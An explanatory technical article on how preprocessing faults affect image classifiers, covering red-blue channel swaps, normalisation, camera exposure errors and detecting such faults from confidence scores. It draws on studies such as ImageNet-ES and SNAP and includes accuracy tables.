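Cameras can introduce a similar fault that is harder to undo. According to Qiu and colleagues, devices often store pictures in formats other than RGB, such as YUV, and the conversion to RGB can go wrong. YUV has one value for brightness (Y) and two for colour. U is based on the difference between blue and brightness, and V on the difference between red and brightness. If a program mixes up U and V, the standard conversion formula for JPEG files turns the red pixel (200, 60, 40) into a blue one, about (52, 99, 227). A plain red-blue swap would give (40, 60, 200) instead, so swapping red and blue afterwards does not restore the original.

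### Undoing the swap

Swapping red and blue a second time restores the picture exactly, because the swap loses no information. The simplest repair is to do this in the code that prepares the picture. If that code can't be changed, the swap can be made inside the network instead.

Each filter in the first layer has one slice of weights per channel. Write $W_1, W_2, W_3$ for the slices, $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for the red, green and blue channels, and $*$ for sliding a slice across a channel. With the correct order, the filter computes

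$$W_1 * x_1 + W_2 * x_2 + W_3 * x_3$$

After the swap, slice $W_1$ is applied to the blue channel and $W_3$ to the red, which gives $W_1 * x_3 + W_2 * x_2 + W_3 * x_1$. Exchanging $W_1$ and $W_3$ in every first-layer filter restores the original sum, so all later layers receive the same values as before the fault. An upside-down picture would require changes to the filters in every layer, but a colour swap requires changes only to the first, because only that layer takes the colour channels as input.

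In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 network whose input had its red and blue channels swapped. The agent had to find the fault and undo it by editing the weights. It restored all the lost accuracy in each of six attempts, running the network only three to seven times per attempt. A set of ready-made scripts, one of which tries all six channel orders on labelled pictures, did practically as well. Retraining all the weights on 500 labelled pictures recovered only 18% of ResNet-50's lost accuracy and made ViT-B/16 less accurate than it was with the fault.

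Normalisation complicates the repair because many networks rescale each channel differently. Li and colleagues used the usual ImageNet constants. The software divides the pixel values by 255, then subtracts 0.485 from red, 0.456 from green and 0.406 from blue. It then divides the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 respectively. A list of constants that starts with 0.485 suggests that the network expects red first. The table shows what the network receives for the red pixel (200, 60, 40).

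| | First channel | Second channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 1.31 | −0.99 | −1.11 |
| Swap after normalisation | −1.11 | −0.99 | 1.31 |
| Swap before normalisation | −1.43 | −0.99 | 1.68 |

If the swap happens after normalisation, the values are right but in the wrong places, and exchanging the filter slices is an exact repair. If it happens before, as when a program forgets to convert a picture from OpenCV, the software also subtracts the red constant from blue and the blue constant from red. Exchanging the slices then gives the network 1.68 for red where 1.31 belongs. An exact repair has to convert the value as well:

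$$\frac{0.225 \times 1.68 + 0.406 - 0.485}{0.229} = 1.31$$

This conversion can go into the first layer's weights and constants, although in a convolutional network, padding may leave small errors at the picture's edge. Swapping the channels back before normalisation avoids the problem, as does a normalisation that treats all three channels alike, such as scaling every value to between −1 and 1.

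The leftover error seems to matter little in practice. Li and colleagues swapped the channels before normalisation, and they describe their reference repair simply as exchanging the channel order of the first layer. That repair recovered the lost accuracy to within about 1%.

Swapping the red and blue channels before normalisation leaves grey pixels unchanged, but swapping them afterwards has the same effect on the network as tinting a mid-grey pixel of (128, 128, 128) to about (149, 128, 108), a light brown. The later swap can therefore slightly impair the classification of black-and-white photographs too.

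### How much accuracy the swap costs

Dakkak and colleagues ran six classifiers on the full ImageNet validation set, once with the correct channel order and once with the wrong one, changing nothing else. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the top label was correct, and the percentage for which the correct label was among the five highest-scoring.

| Network | Top label, correct order | Top label, swapped | Top five, correct order | Top five, swapped |
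|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 88.4 |
| MobileNet | 73.3 | 59.2 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 77.4 | 63.2 | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 77.2 | 63.4 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| VGG16 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 91.3 | 82.8 |
| VGG19 | 74.2 | 60.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 |

Swapping the red and blue channels lowers accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, or between a seventh and a fifth of its original value. ResNet-50 loses a little over half as much as it did in Maheshwari's test with vertically flipped pictures.

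Confusing the layout of the channels is far more destructive than swapping red and blue. Some networks expect the three colour values of each pixel side by side, while others expect the whole red channel, then the whole green channel, then the whole blue channel. Dakkak and colleagues report very low accuracy when these two layouts are confused. Somebody would probably notice that within minutes, whereas a classifier with swapped colours still gets about 60% of ImageNet pictures right.

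Qiu and colleagues compared the swap with other image preparation errors on Google's Pixel 3 and Pixel 4 phones. They tested several ImageNet classifiers, including Inception v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 v2 and three versions of MobileNet. Their app read ImageNet pictures from the phone's storage instead of its camera, so the true labels were known. In the baseline run, the app prepared the pictures exactly as in training, and each other run introduced one fault.

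| Fault | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19 |
| Wrong range of pixel values | up to 20 |
| Quarter turn | 21–39 |

The resizing fault was shrinking the pictures with bilinear resampling, which can create jagged false patterns, instead of area averaging. The wrong range was a normalisation error, such as scaling pixel values to 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. The quarter turn did the most damage, even though most of the networks had reportedly seen randomly rotated and flipped pictures in training.

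Losses from the swap vary widely across networks, probably because networks differ in how much they rely on structure and how much on the pixel values themselves, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. The losses Dakkak and colleagues measured fall within this range. The two studies tested some of the same architectures with different software and hardware, so a quirk of one test program is unlikely to explain the result.

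Swapped channels affect other vision tasks less than classification. Qiu and colleagues also tested object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they recognise. Swapped channels or a wrong value range lowered the detectors' mean average precision, a standard score out of 100, by at most 4 points, and the resizing method changed it by only 0.1. Li and colleagues found a similarly small effect on DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel of a picture, which lost between 1% and 8% of its score. The categories may explain the difference, because DeepLabV3 had to recognise only 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and buses, whereas ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, some of which differ mainly in coat colour.

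### Which classes depend most on colour

In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) measured how wrong colours affect each class. They reordered the colour channels of the validation pictures that VGG16 had labelled correctly, then counted how many in each class it still labelled correctly. The table shows some of the most and least affected classes.

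| Class | Pictures correct before | Still correct afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a red-brown hound) | 31 | 0 |
| French loaf | 27 | 0 |
| Orange | 35 | 1 |
| School bus | 42 | 8 |
| Minivan | 21 | 83 |
| Weimaraner (a grey hunting dog) | 44 | 97 |
| Zebra | 47 | 100 |

In 80 of the 1,000 classes, the network lost at least three quarters of its correct labels when the channels were swapped. Nearly every school bus in the training pictures is yellow, so the network learned to rely on that colour to recognise them, whereas minivans come in many colours. The swap leaves a Weimaraner's grey coat grey but gives a redbone's red-brown coat a colour that no dog has, though both breeds are large and short-haired.

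These percentages do not apply directly to a red-blue swap, because Wagner and colleagues cycled all three channels by one place in each direction and averaged the results. Cycling also recolours green objects, which a red-blue swap barely changes. Classifiers should therefore recognise cucumbers and frogs more often after a red-blue swap. Oranges and yellow buses still turn blue or cyan, so there is little reason to expect much better results for them. The counts per class are also small.

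VGG16 recognised almost no oranges when the red and blue channels were swapped, but turning an orange made no difference in the tests by Bunne and colleagues. For a fruit classifier, the channel order may therefore matter much more than the camera's orientation.

### Wrong colours, missing colours and newer networks

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, removed colour information from 49,101 ImageNet pictures in several ways. They did not test a swap, but their results help show how large its effect is. The table gives the percentage of correct top labels. For the "Greyscale" column, they set the colour saturation to zero, and for the columns to its right, they set one or two channels to zero.

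| Network | Original | Greyscale | No red | No green | No blue | Only blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 32.6 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 0.9 |
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 57.3 | 47.5 | 25.2 | 56.2 | 9.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 67.4 | 60.6 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 18.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 81.9 | 61.6 |
| NFNet-F5 | 85.6 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 60.8 |

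Swapping the red and blue channels does about as much harm as removing colour. VGG19 loses 15 points without colour, and it lost 14 when Dakkak and colleagues swapped the channels. ResNets lose 11 points without colour and 14 with the swap, though the two studies probably used versions of different depth.

Wrong colours can also steer a network towards particular wrong answers. De and Pedersen found that pictures with only the blue channel were often labelled as underwater things, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. Pictures they shifted towards red tended to be labelled "meat market", "pomegranate" or "red wine". Swapped channels in a warehouse camera might similarly lead a classifier to give a run of labels for blue products.

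The losses from missing channels could partly come from darker pictures or weaker contrast. In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) laid a half-transparent layer of a single colour over each picture. A mid-grey layer lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%, a green one to 51.7% and a magenta one to 49.3%. All three layers weaken contrast by the same amount, so most of the extra loss with green and magenta must come from the tint.

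Larger and better-trained networks depend less on colour. The loss from greyscale falls from 10 points in EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in its family, to 5 in B7, the largest. NFNet-F5, another large network, also loses 5. If the swap and greyscale still cause similar losses in such networks, the loss from the swap would be around 5 points instead of 11 to 14. This is only a rough guess, because training collections contain some black-and-white photographs but hardly any blue tomatoes, so a large network may cope better with missing colours than with wrong ones.

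Recent measurements by Li and colleagues show how much of the lost accuracy a repair recovers, but not the accuracy with swapped channels. Their main comparison included only faults that reduced a model's accuracy by at least a tenth on two of three test samples. The swap met this threshold, so ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 probably both lost at least that much. Both architectures are several years old, and no study seems to have measured the effect of a plain red-blue swap on the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026.

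## What happens when images are too dark or too bright?

Unlike a flip or a colour swap, a wrong exposure can permanently destroy part of the picture, and it can be slight or severe. In recent tests, classifiers did best on pictures that had received between a quarter and four times the right amount of light. A fixed camera's exposure can easily fall outside that range.

### Shutter time, aperture and gain

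The brightness of a photograph of a given scene depends on the shutter time $t$, the aperture and the gain (ISO) $S$. Photographers describe the aperture, the opening in the lens, by an f-number $N$, the focal length divided by the width of the opening, so f/16 is a smaller opening than f/5. The recorded signal is proportional to

$$\frac{t\,S}{N^2}$$

Photographers measure changes in exposure in stops, where one stop is a factor of two. Doubling the shutter time from 1/60 to 1/30 of a second adds one stop. So does raising the ISO from 200 to 400, or opening the aperture from f/8 to f/5.6, since (8/5.6)² is about 2.

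Many combinations of shutter time, aperture and gain give the same brightness but different pictures. As Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, a long shutter time blurs anything that moves, a wide aperture keeps only a narrow range of distances in focus, and a high gain can add noise. Much of this noise occurs because photons arrive at random. A sensor cell that should receive 10,000 photons is typically off by about 100, or 1%, while a cell that should receive 100 is off by about 10, or 10%. Raising the gain makes the second cell look as bright as the first, but it also magnifies the error.

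A camera in a dim room can get a bright enough picture by using a longer exposure, which causes blur, a wider aperture, which makes the focus shallower, or higher gain, which makes noise more visible. Phones can't use a wider aperture because theirs are fixed, as Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024) note in *Forensic Camera Identification*.

### How a fixed camera ends up wrongly exposed

An installer may set the exposure by hand on a bright day and leave it there. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025), a study of camera settings, equates 1,000 lux with an overcast day and 10 lux with twilight. A camera set for the overcast day will take pictures that are 6.6 stops too dark at twilight, because there is only a hundredth of the light. New lamps or a closed blind cause smaller exposure errors.

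Automatic exposure prevents most of these faults. The camera measures the brightness of some or all of the frame, called the metering area, and adjusts its settings until the average reaches a target. The objects of interest are badly exposed when the metering area contains something much brighter or darker than they are. Suppose a window fills a fifth of the frame and is 30 times as bright as the shelves that fill the rest. The average is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 times the brightness of the shelves. A camera that keeps the average constant cuts the exposure by a factor of 6.8, so the shelves come out 2.8 stops darker than they would without the window. A black wall has the opposite effect. It lowers the average, so the camera raises the exposure and a pale object in front of the wall comes out too bright.

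Automatic exposure can also reach its limits. A camera that delivers 60 pictures a second can't keep its shutter open longer than 1/60 of a second. Once the aperture is fully open and the gain is at its maximum, any further loss of light makes the picture darker.

### How lost light changes the pixel values

Write $L$ for the light on a pixel, as a fraction of the most that the camera can record. The stored value is roughly $X = 255\,L^{1/2.2}$. This compression, gamma coding, gives dark tones a larger share of the 256 available values. (Real cameras adjust the curve further.) If the light falls to a fraction $k$, the stored value becomes

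$$255\,(kL)^{1/2.2} = k^{1/2.2}\,X$$

Losing light therefore multiplies every stored value by the same factor, $c = k^{1/2.2}$. This justifies the usual simulation of under-exposure, which replaces each value $X$ with $c \cdot X$. Sun and Lampert applied it to ImageNet pictures before normalisation, using eight factors from 1/2 to 1/100.

The factors represent larger changes in light than they appear to. Halving the stored values corresponds to $k = (1/2)^{2.2} = 0.22$, a 78% loss of light. In general, a factor of $c$ equals a loss of $2.2 \log_2(1/c)$ stops.

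| Factor $c$ | Light lost (stops) | Grey levels left |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.2 | about 128 |
| 1/5 | 5.1 | 52 |
| 1/20 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 1/50 | 12.4 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the program rounds the results to whole numbers. With $c = 1/50$, even pure white drops from 255 to 5.1, so only the values 0 to 5 remain. If the program keeps the fractions, the picture loses no detail, and dividing by $c$ restores it. A real photograph that is 12 stops too dark would be worse than either version, because noise would hide most of the scene.

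### Why over-exposure is harder to simulate

The usual formula for over-exposure moves every value towards white:

$$X' = 255 - c\,(255 - X)$$

With $c = 1/2$, it turns stored values of 100 and 200 into 177.5 and 227.5. A real camera that receives 2.2 stops too much light instead doubles the stored values, up to the limit of 255. The table compares the two.

| Original value | Formula, $c = 1/2$ | Real camera, 2.2 stops too bright |
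|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 152.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 177.5 | 200 |
| 200 | 227.5 | 255 |
| 240 | 247.5 | 255 |

The formula turns black into mid-grey and halves the contrast everywhere, so the image looks foggy. In the real photograph, black stays black and the darker tones gain contrast, but every value of 128 or above becomes pure white. A program can reverse the formula, apart from rounding errors, by computing $255 - (255 - X')/c$, but no program can reverse the clipping, because a stored 255 may have been a 130 or a 240.

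Over-exposure does not always cause clipping. Martin and colleagues used 2,800 phone photographs taken at three times the automatic ISO and twice the automatic shutter time, which made them 2.6 stops too bright. Their software classed a pixel as saturated if its value was the highest in the picture, was at least 250, and was shared by an adjacent pixel. None of the photographs contained a saturated pixel. These were indoor scenes with typical lighting, and a window or lamp in the frame would probably have clipped.

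Sun and Lampert used the formulas to study confidence scores and did not report accuracy. An earlier result gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in one case. Supplying values from 0 to 1 to a network that expects −1 to 1 has the same effect as replacing $X$ with $127.5 + X/2$, which is the over-exposure formula with $c = 1/2$. This was among the range errors that lowered accuracy by up to 20 points in the phone tests by Qiu and colleagues.

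### Why normalisation does not remove the shift

Normalisation sounds as if it should correct the brightness, but it uses the same constants for every picture. Write $m$ for the constant that the software subtracts and $s$ for the one it divides by, so that the network normally receives $z = (X/255 - m)/s$. With simulated under-exposure it receives

$$z' = c\,z - (1-c)\,\frac{m}{s}$$

and with simulated over-exposure

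$$z' = c\,z + (1-c)\,\frac{1-m}{s}$$

For the green channel, the usual ImageNet constants are $m = 0.456$ and $s = 0.224$. With $c = 1/2$, the network receives $0.5z - 1.02$ for the darkened picture and $0.5z + 1.21$ for the brightened one. Both versions have half the contrast, and both shifts are large, since most normalised values in training lie between about −2 and 2. Many convolutional networks also rescale the values between their layers, but after training they normally use stored constants for this too.

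Normalising each picture by its own average and spread would cancel both $c$ and the shift. It would also remove real differences in brightness, such as the difference between a white cup and a grey cup that each fill the frame, and it could not restore clipped detail.

### ImageNet-ES: 202,000 photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-ES to measure the effect with a real camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 classes, on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen. For each picture, they switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the ISO, shutter time and aperture.

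For the 1,000 test pictures, the manual settings were ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000; shutter times of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second; and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16. That makes 27 combinations, and the camera took another five shots with automatic exposure. For the other 1,000 pictures, meant for developing methods, each setting had four values, making 64 combinations. A program cropped the photographs to the displayed picture, and three people checked the results.

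The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each network labelled correctly. "Best" is the single manual setting with the highest accuracy, and the researchers needed the true labels to identify it. SwinV2 is a family of transformers, and OpenCLIP networks learned from two billion captioned pictures.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Originals | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
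|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-T | 28 | 90.7 | 54.2 | 63.1 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 | 94.3 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 92.7 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
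| DINOv2-b | 90 | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 92.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 1,100 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

When the screen is photographed at the best setting, ResNet-50 loses only 6 points and the largest networks lose almost nothing. Most of the loss in the other columns therefore comes from the camera settings.

The average over manual settings covers a huge range of exposures. The brightest combination records a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest, a difference of 17 stops, so some photographs must be almost black or almost white. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of pictures correctly at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. The average reflects the researchers' choice of settings and does not predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose with a typical badly exposed camera.

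More surprisingly, seven of the ten networks in the table did worse with automatic exposure than with settings spread over 17 stops, even though a camera that adjusts itself should do better. Baek and colleagues point out that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, which may not suit a network. Metering may also have contributed, though they did not test this. If the dark room took up much of the frame, the camera would have over-exposed the lit screen, just as it over-exposes a pale object against a black wall.

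Automatic exposure partly compensated for changes in the room's lighting. With it, switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points across the four networks Baek and colleagues compared. At a fixed manual setting, the change was as large as 18.2 points.

Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, found similar figures in a later test of CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on captioned pictures. It labelled 87.6% of the original pictures correctly but only 49.0% of the ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure. They also tried seven methods that help the network adapt to each photograph, for instance by comparing its answers on several altered copies. Adding copies with changed brightness, colour saturation and hue lowered the accuracy of all seven by 0.3 to 8.1 percentage points, so editing the photographs afterwards did not make up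 for light that the sensor had failed to record properly.

### Is a photograph of a picture a fair test?

Baek and colleagues acknowledge, as weaknesses of their method, that a screen gives off light, whereas most objects only reflect it, and that a flat picture casts no shadows when the lamps change. The camera settings are also unusual. According to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), ISO values in the development part of ImageNet-ES run from 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200 in a collection of Flickr photographs.

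Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, answered the first half of the objection with a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed the prints under six kinds of lighting, producing 192,000 photographs. Accuracy was far lower than with the screen. With automatic exposure, the twelve networks averaged 34.2%, compared with 59.8% on ImageNet-ES. ResNet-50 scored 17.6% with automatic exposure and 12.0% on average over the manual settings.

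A re-test from November 2026 shows that much of this loss has a cause other than exposure, so these figures overstate the damage exposure does to pictures of things that reflect light. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the pictures again and photographed them at five light levels with the same 27 manual settings. They varied only the print size and the lens zoom. In the small version, each pixel of the original became one printed dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide was about 2 cm wide in print. The large version was 13 cm wide. The table gives the average accuracy of twelve network configurations, with the released photographs of the same 20 pictures in the last row.

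| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best single manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 53.9 | 31.2 | 55.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 37.4 | 60.5 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 56.4 | 86.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 58.9 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4 | 19.8 | 51.5 |

Enlarging the print and zooming in raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 34 points, with the light and the camera's exposure program unchanged. The 2025 dataset therefore mixes at least two faults, poor exposure and poor reproduction of detail, so its accuracy figures do not measure the effect of exposure alone.

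The released automatic photographs also look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest a metering error may be why. If a small picture sits on a large white page, the camera may choose an exposure that suits the page and leaves the picture too dark. They say printing quality, lighting or differences between cameras could also explain it, and they cannot tell which explanation is right without the uncropped originals.

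Exposure still had a large effect in the re-test. Even with the large, zoomed-in print, accuracy fell from 87.6% with automatic exposure to an average of 58.9% across the manual settings. ResNet-50 fell from 71.3% to 41.0%, and DINOv2-g, the largest network, from 95.0% to 68.6%. However, the re-test did not support the earlier claim about automatic exposure. In all four new set-ups, automatic exposure did about as well as the best single manual setting, so its poor results on the two earlier datasets probably had more to do with how the researchers photographed the pictures than with automatic exposure in general.

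Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting. The networks averaged 62.5% with automatic exposure and 41.3% over 288 manual settings. Four objects are too few for a reliable figure, but automatic exposure also scored higher than the manual average with the prints.

### Real objects, one stop at a time

SNAP, a dataset by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, is the most informative test of how much exposure error a classifier can tolerate. They arranged 100 scenes on a grey cloth, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, ties or keyboards. They photographed every scene at 1,000 and at 10 lux with all available combinations of shutter time, ISO and aperture, in steps of one stop. Discarding pictures that were more than 95% pure black or pure white left 37,558, which they grouped by how many stops each was above or below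 the camera's automatic exposure.

All 23 classifiers performed best within about two stops of the automatic exposure. In that range, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their usual ImageNet accuracy. Outside it, every classifier got worse, and dark pictures did more harm than bright ones. For 16 object detectors, bright pictures did more harm. The study does not explain the difference.

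Size and training data mattered more than architecture. ConvNeXt-XXL, a very large convolutional network trained on two billion captioned pictures, still labelled over 70% of the photographs correctly when they were five stops too dark or eight stops too bright. Photographs at those exposures look almost entirely black or white. The task was easy, with big objects on a plain background, so a classifier in a cluttered shop would probably do worse at the same exposure.

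People can easily see an exposure error of two stops. Three people sorted phone photographs into normal, too dark (by two stops) and too bright (by 2.6 stops) for Martin and colleagues, and their answers agreed almost perfectly with the camera settings. An operator who looks at the pictures may therefore notice a wrong exposure before it reduces accuracy much, but would not notice that a picture of an unfamiliar scene was mirrored or colour-swapped.

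SNAP also shows that a classifier's results can change with camera settings even when the exposure stays the same. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared nearly identical photographs of the same scene, taken at the same exposure but with different combinations of settings. For each group of photographs, they divided the standard deviation of a classifier's results by the average and counted the groups where the ratio was above 1. If each result is either right or wrong, a ratio above 1 means that the classifier was right at least once but less than about half the time. The ratio was above 1 in nearly 10% of the groups for the five best classifiers, and in over 20% for some others. This measure leaves out groups where a classifier was wrong only occasionally, so it understates the inconsistency.

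Noise and focus are the likely reasons, since they vary between settings that give equal brightness. Networks pick up traces of camera settings. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* reports that a simple classifier could tell which of four ISO values, shutter times or apertures the camera had used for an ImageNet-ES photograph far more often than chance, using only a network's internal representation of the image.

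### Do people and classifiers prefer the same pictures?

Adjusting a camera until the picture looks good does not always produce the best input for a classifier. In ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues found that some photographs from the settings that gave the highest accuracy were so pale that people had trouble recognising the object, while some from the settings that gave the lowest accuracy were easy to recognise. In examples from ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a ResNet-50 scored 64% to 67% on photographs that looked too dark or too bright, and 20% to 49% on those taken with automatic or human-friendly settings.

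A network can recognise objects in a picture that looks black to people because it works on the pixel values. Two neighbouring areas with the values 2 and 4 look identical on most screens, but a filter can still respond to the difference, and later layers can amplify it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested this indirectly. They showed 43 people 8,600 of the SNAP photographs for a fifth of a second each, asked what the objects were or how many there were, and put the same questions to 13 multimodal models.

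People were more accurate than the models on well-exposed pictures, peaking at 89% against 80% for the best model. When pictures were more than three stops too dark, people could only guess, and the models did better. On pictures that were too bright, people remained highly accurate and beat nearly all the models. The short viewing time probably lowered people's accuracy, since people can see more in a dark picture when they look at it for longer.

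The examples from the two ImageNet-ES datasets now deserve less weight. Yuan and colleagues found that automatic exposure, which camera makers design for human eyes, was as good as any other single setting once the print was large and sharp. Choosing a setting for each picture could still improve results. With the large, zoomed-in print, the networks gave the right label at at least one of the 27 manual settings in 95.8% of cases, 8 percentage points more than with automatic exposure. Some of that gap is luck, because a network with 27 attempts at each picture will sometimes be right by chance.

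An installer can therefore reasonably start with an exposure setting that produces good-looking pictures, but only testing the classifier on labelled pictures from that camera can confirm that the setting is good.

### Unfamiliar pictures or missing detail?

Bad exposure can make a classifier less accurate, either because the picture is unlike those in training or because it has lost detail that the classifier needs. The first problem is likely with common training collections. Kotseruba and Tsotsos read the camera settings of 44.7 million photographs from 13 such collections and found that cameras had chosen the settings automatically for 50% to 80% of them, so most are presumably well exposed. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) found that nearly 90% of the pictures in COCO, a popular collection for object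 detection, had short shutter times and an ISO of at most 800. The accuracy of four detectors varied widely outside this range, but few pictures were available to measure it.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) separated the two problems in a study of car detection, *Neural Network Generalization*. They simulated a car's camera in computer-generated street scenes, with three ways of controlling the exposure. The global method sets the exposure by the brightest part of the whole frame, so a bright sky leaves the cars too dark. The centre-weighted method uses only the region in front of the car. Bracketing combines three shots with exposures of 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds. They trained a detector on each kind of picture and tested it on all three. The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect, and repeated training runs differed by less than 0.01.

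| Tested on | Trained on global | Trained on centre-weighted | Trained on bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Centre-weighted | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Bracketing | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A detector trained on badly exposed pictures scores no better on them than one trained on well-exposed pictures, which scores 0.71. If unfamiliarity were the problem, training on badly exposed pictures should have clearly helped. The dark cars must have lost detail that training cannot replace.

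Liu and colleagues also changed the gamma curve, which alters a picture's brightness but keeps nearly all its detail. The detectors did about equally well across a wide range of curves, as long as the training and test pictures shared the same one. When the curves' exponents differed by more than 0.1, for instance 0.1 in training and 0.3 in testing, the scores were poor. The detectors failed on these pictures because they had learned from pictures with a different curve, even though the detail was still there.

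Ärje, Melvad and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for classifying insects and spiders in *Automatic image-based identification and biomass estimation of invertebrates*. They dropped 533 specimens of nine species through a tank of ethanol and photographed them as they sank. They used shutter times of 1, 1.5 and 2 milliseconds and apertures of f/3.8, f/8 and f/16, which together span about five stops. For each of the nine combinations, they retrained two networks, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, and tested them on other specimens photographed at the same settings.

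Accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 96.3%. The longest shutter time with the middle aperture gave the best result, producing sharp pictures with plenty of light. The smallest aperture tended to do worst, but most differences between settings were no larger than the variation between random divisions of the specimens into training and test sets. The networks also had an easier task than most, because the machine took many pictures of each specimen and the species was chosen by a vote across the predictions for those pictures.

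Within this range, then, no setting removed the detail that separates the species, and a network could learn to classify images taken at any setting. Each network was trained and used with the same settings, so the experiment does not measure an exposure fault. Ärje and colleagues did not test a network trained at f/3.8 and then used at f/16, where the camera would let in about an eighteenth as much light as in training.

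## Can the classifier's own outputs reveal the fault?

The simplest check is to raise an alarm when the classifier's confidence score for a label is low, but this works badly on single pictures for most of the faults covered so far. Combined scores from a few hundred pictures can reveal an upside-down camera or swapped colours, provided somebody recorded the normal scores while the camera was working properly. Mirroring often has no detectable effect on the scores.

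The main evidence comes from the journal version of *KS(conf)*, in which Sun and Lampert tested five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. MobileNet25 and SqueezeNet are small networks for phones and other devices with little computing power. ResNet50 and VGG19 were standard research networks. NASNetAlarge was among the most accurate of its time and gave the wrong top label for 17.5% of pictures, compared with 48.4% for MobileNet25. For each fault, Sun and Lampert altered 100,000 test pictures and compared the confidence scores with those for the originals. They used no true labels, so their results show how a fault changes confidence but not accuracy.

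### One picture at a time

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a picture's confidence score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more faulty pictures but causes more false alarms, because networks also give low scores to normal pictures of difficult objects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of faulty pictures that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal pictures that do.

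Sun and Lampert describe the effect of each fault with two numbers. The AUC is the probability that a random normal picture gets a higher confidence score than a random faulty one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all sets of score values, between the share of normal scores and the share of faulty scores in the set. If 40% of normal scores and 70% of faulty scores are below 0.6, TV is at least 0.3.

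TV limits every test that uses only the confidence score of a single picture, however clever the test is. Any such test raises the alarm for some set of scores. Its FPR is the share of normal scores in that set and its TPR is the share of faulty ones, so by the definition of TV

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \text{TV}$$

The limit on the AUC of a threshold test follows from this. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The curve cannot rise above FPR + TV, which cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV off the top left corner of the unit square. Therefore

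$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 2\,\text{TV} - \text{TV}^2\right)$$

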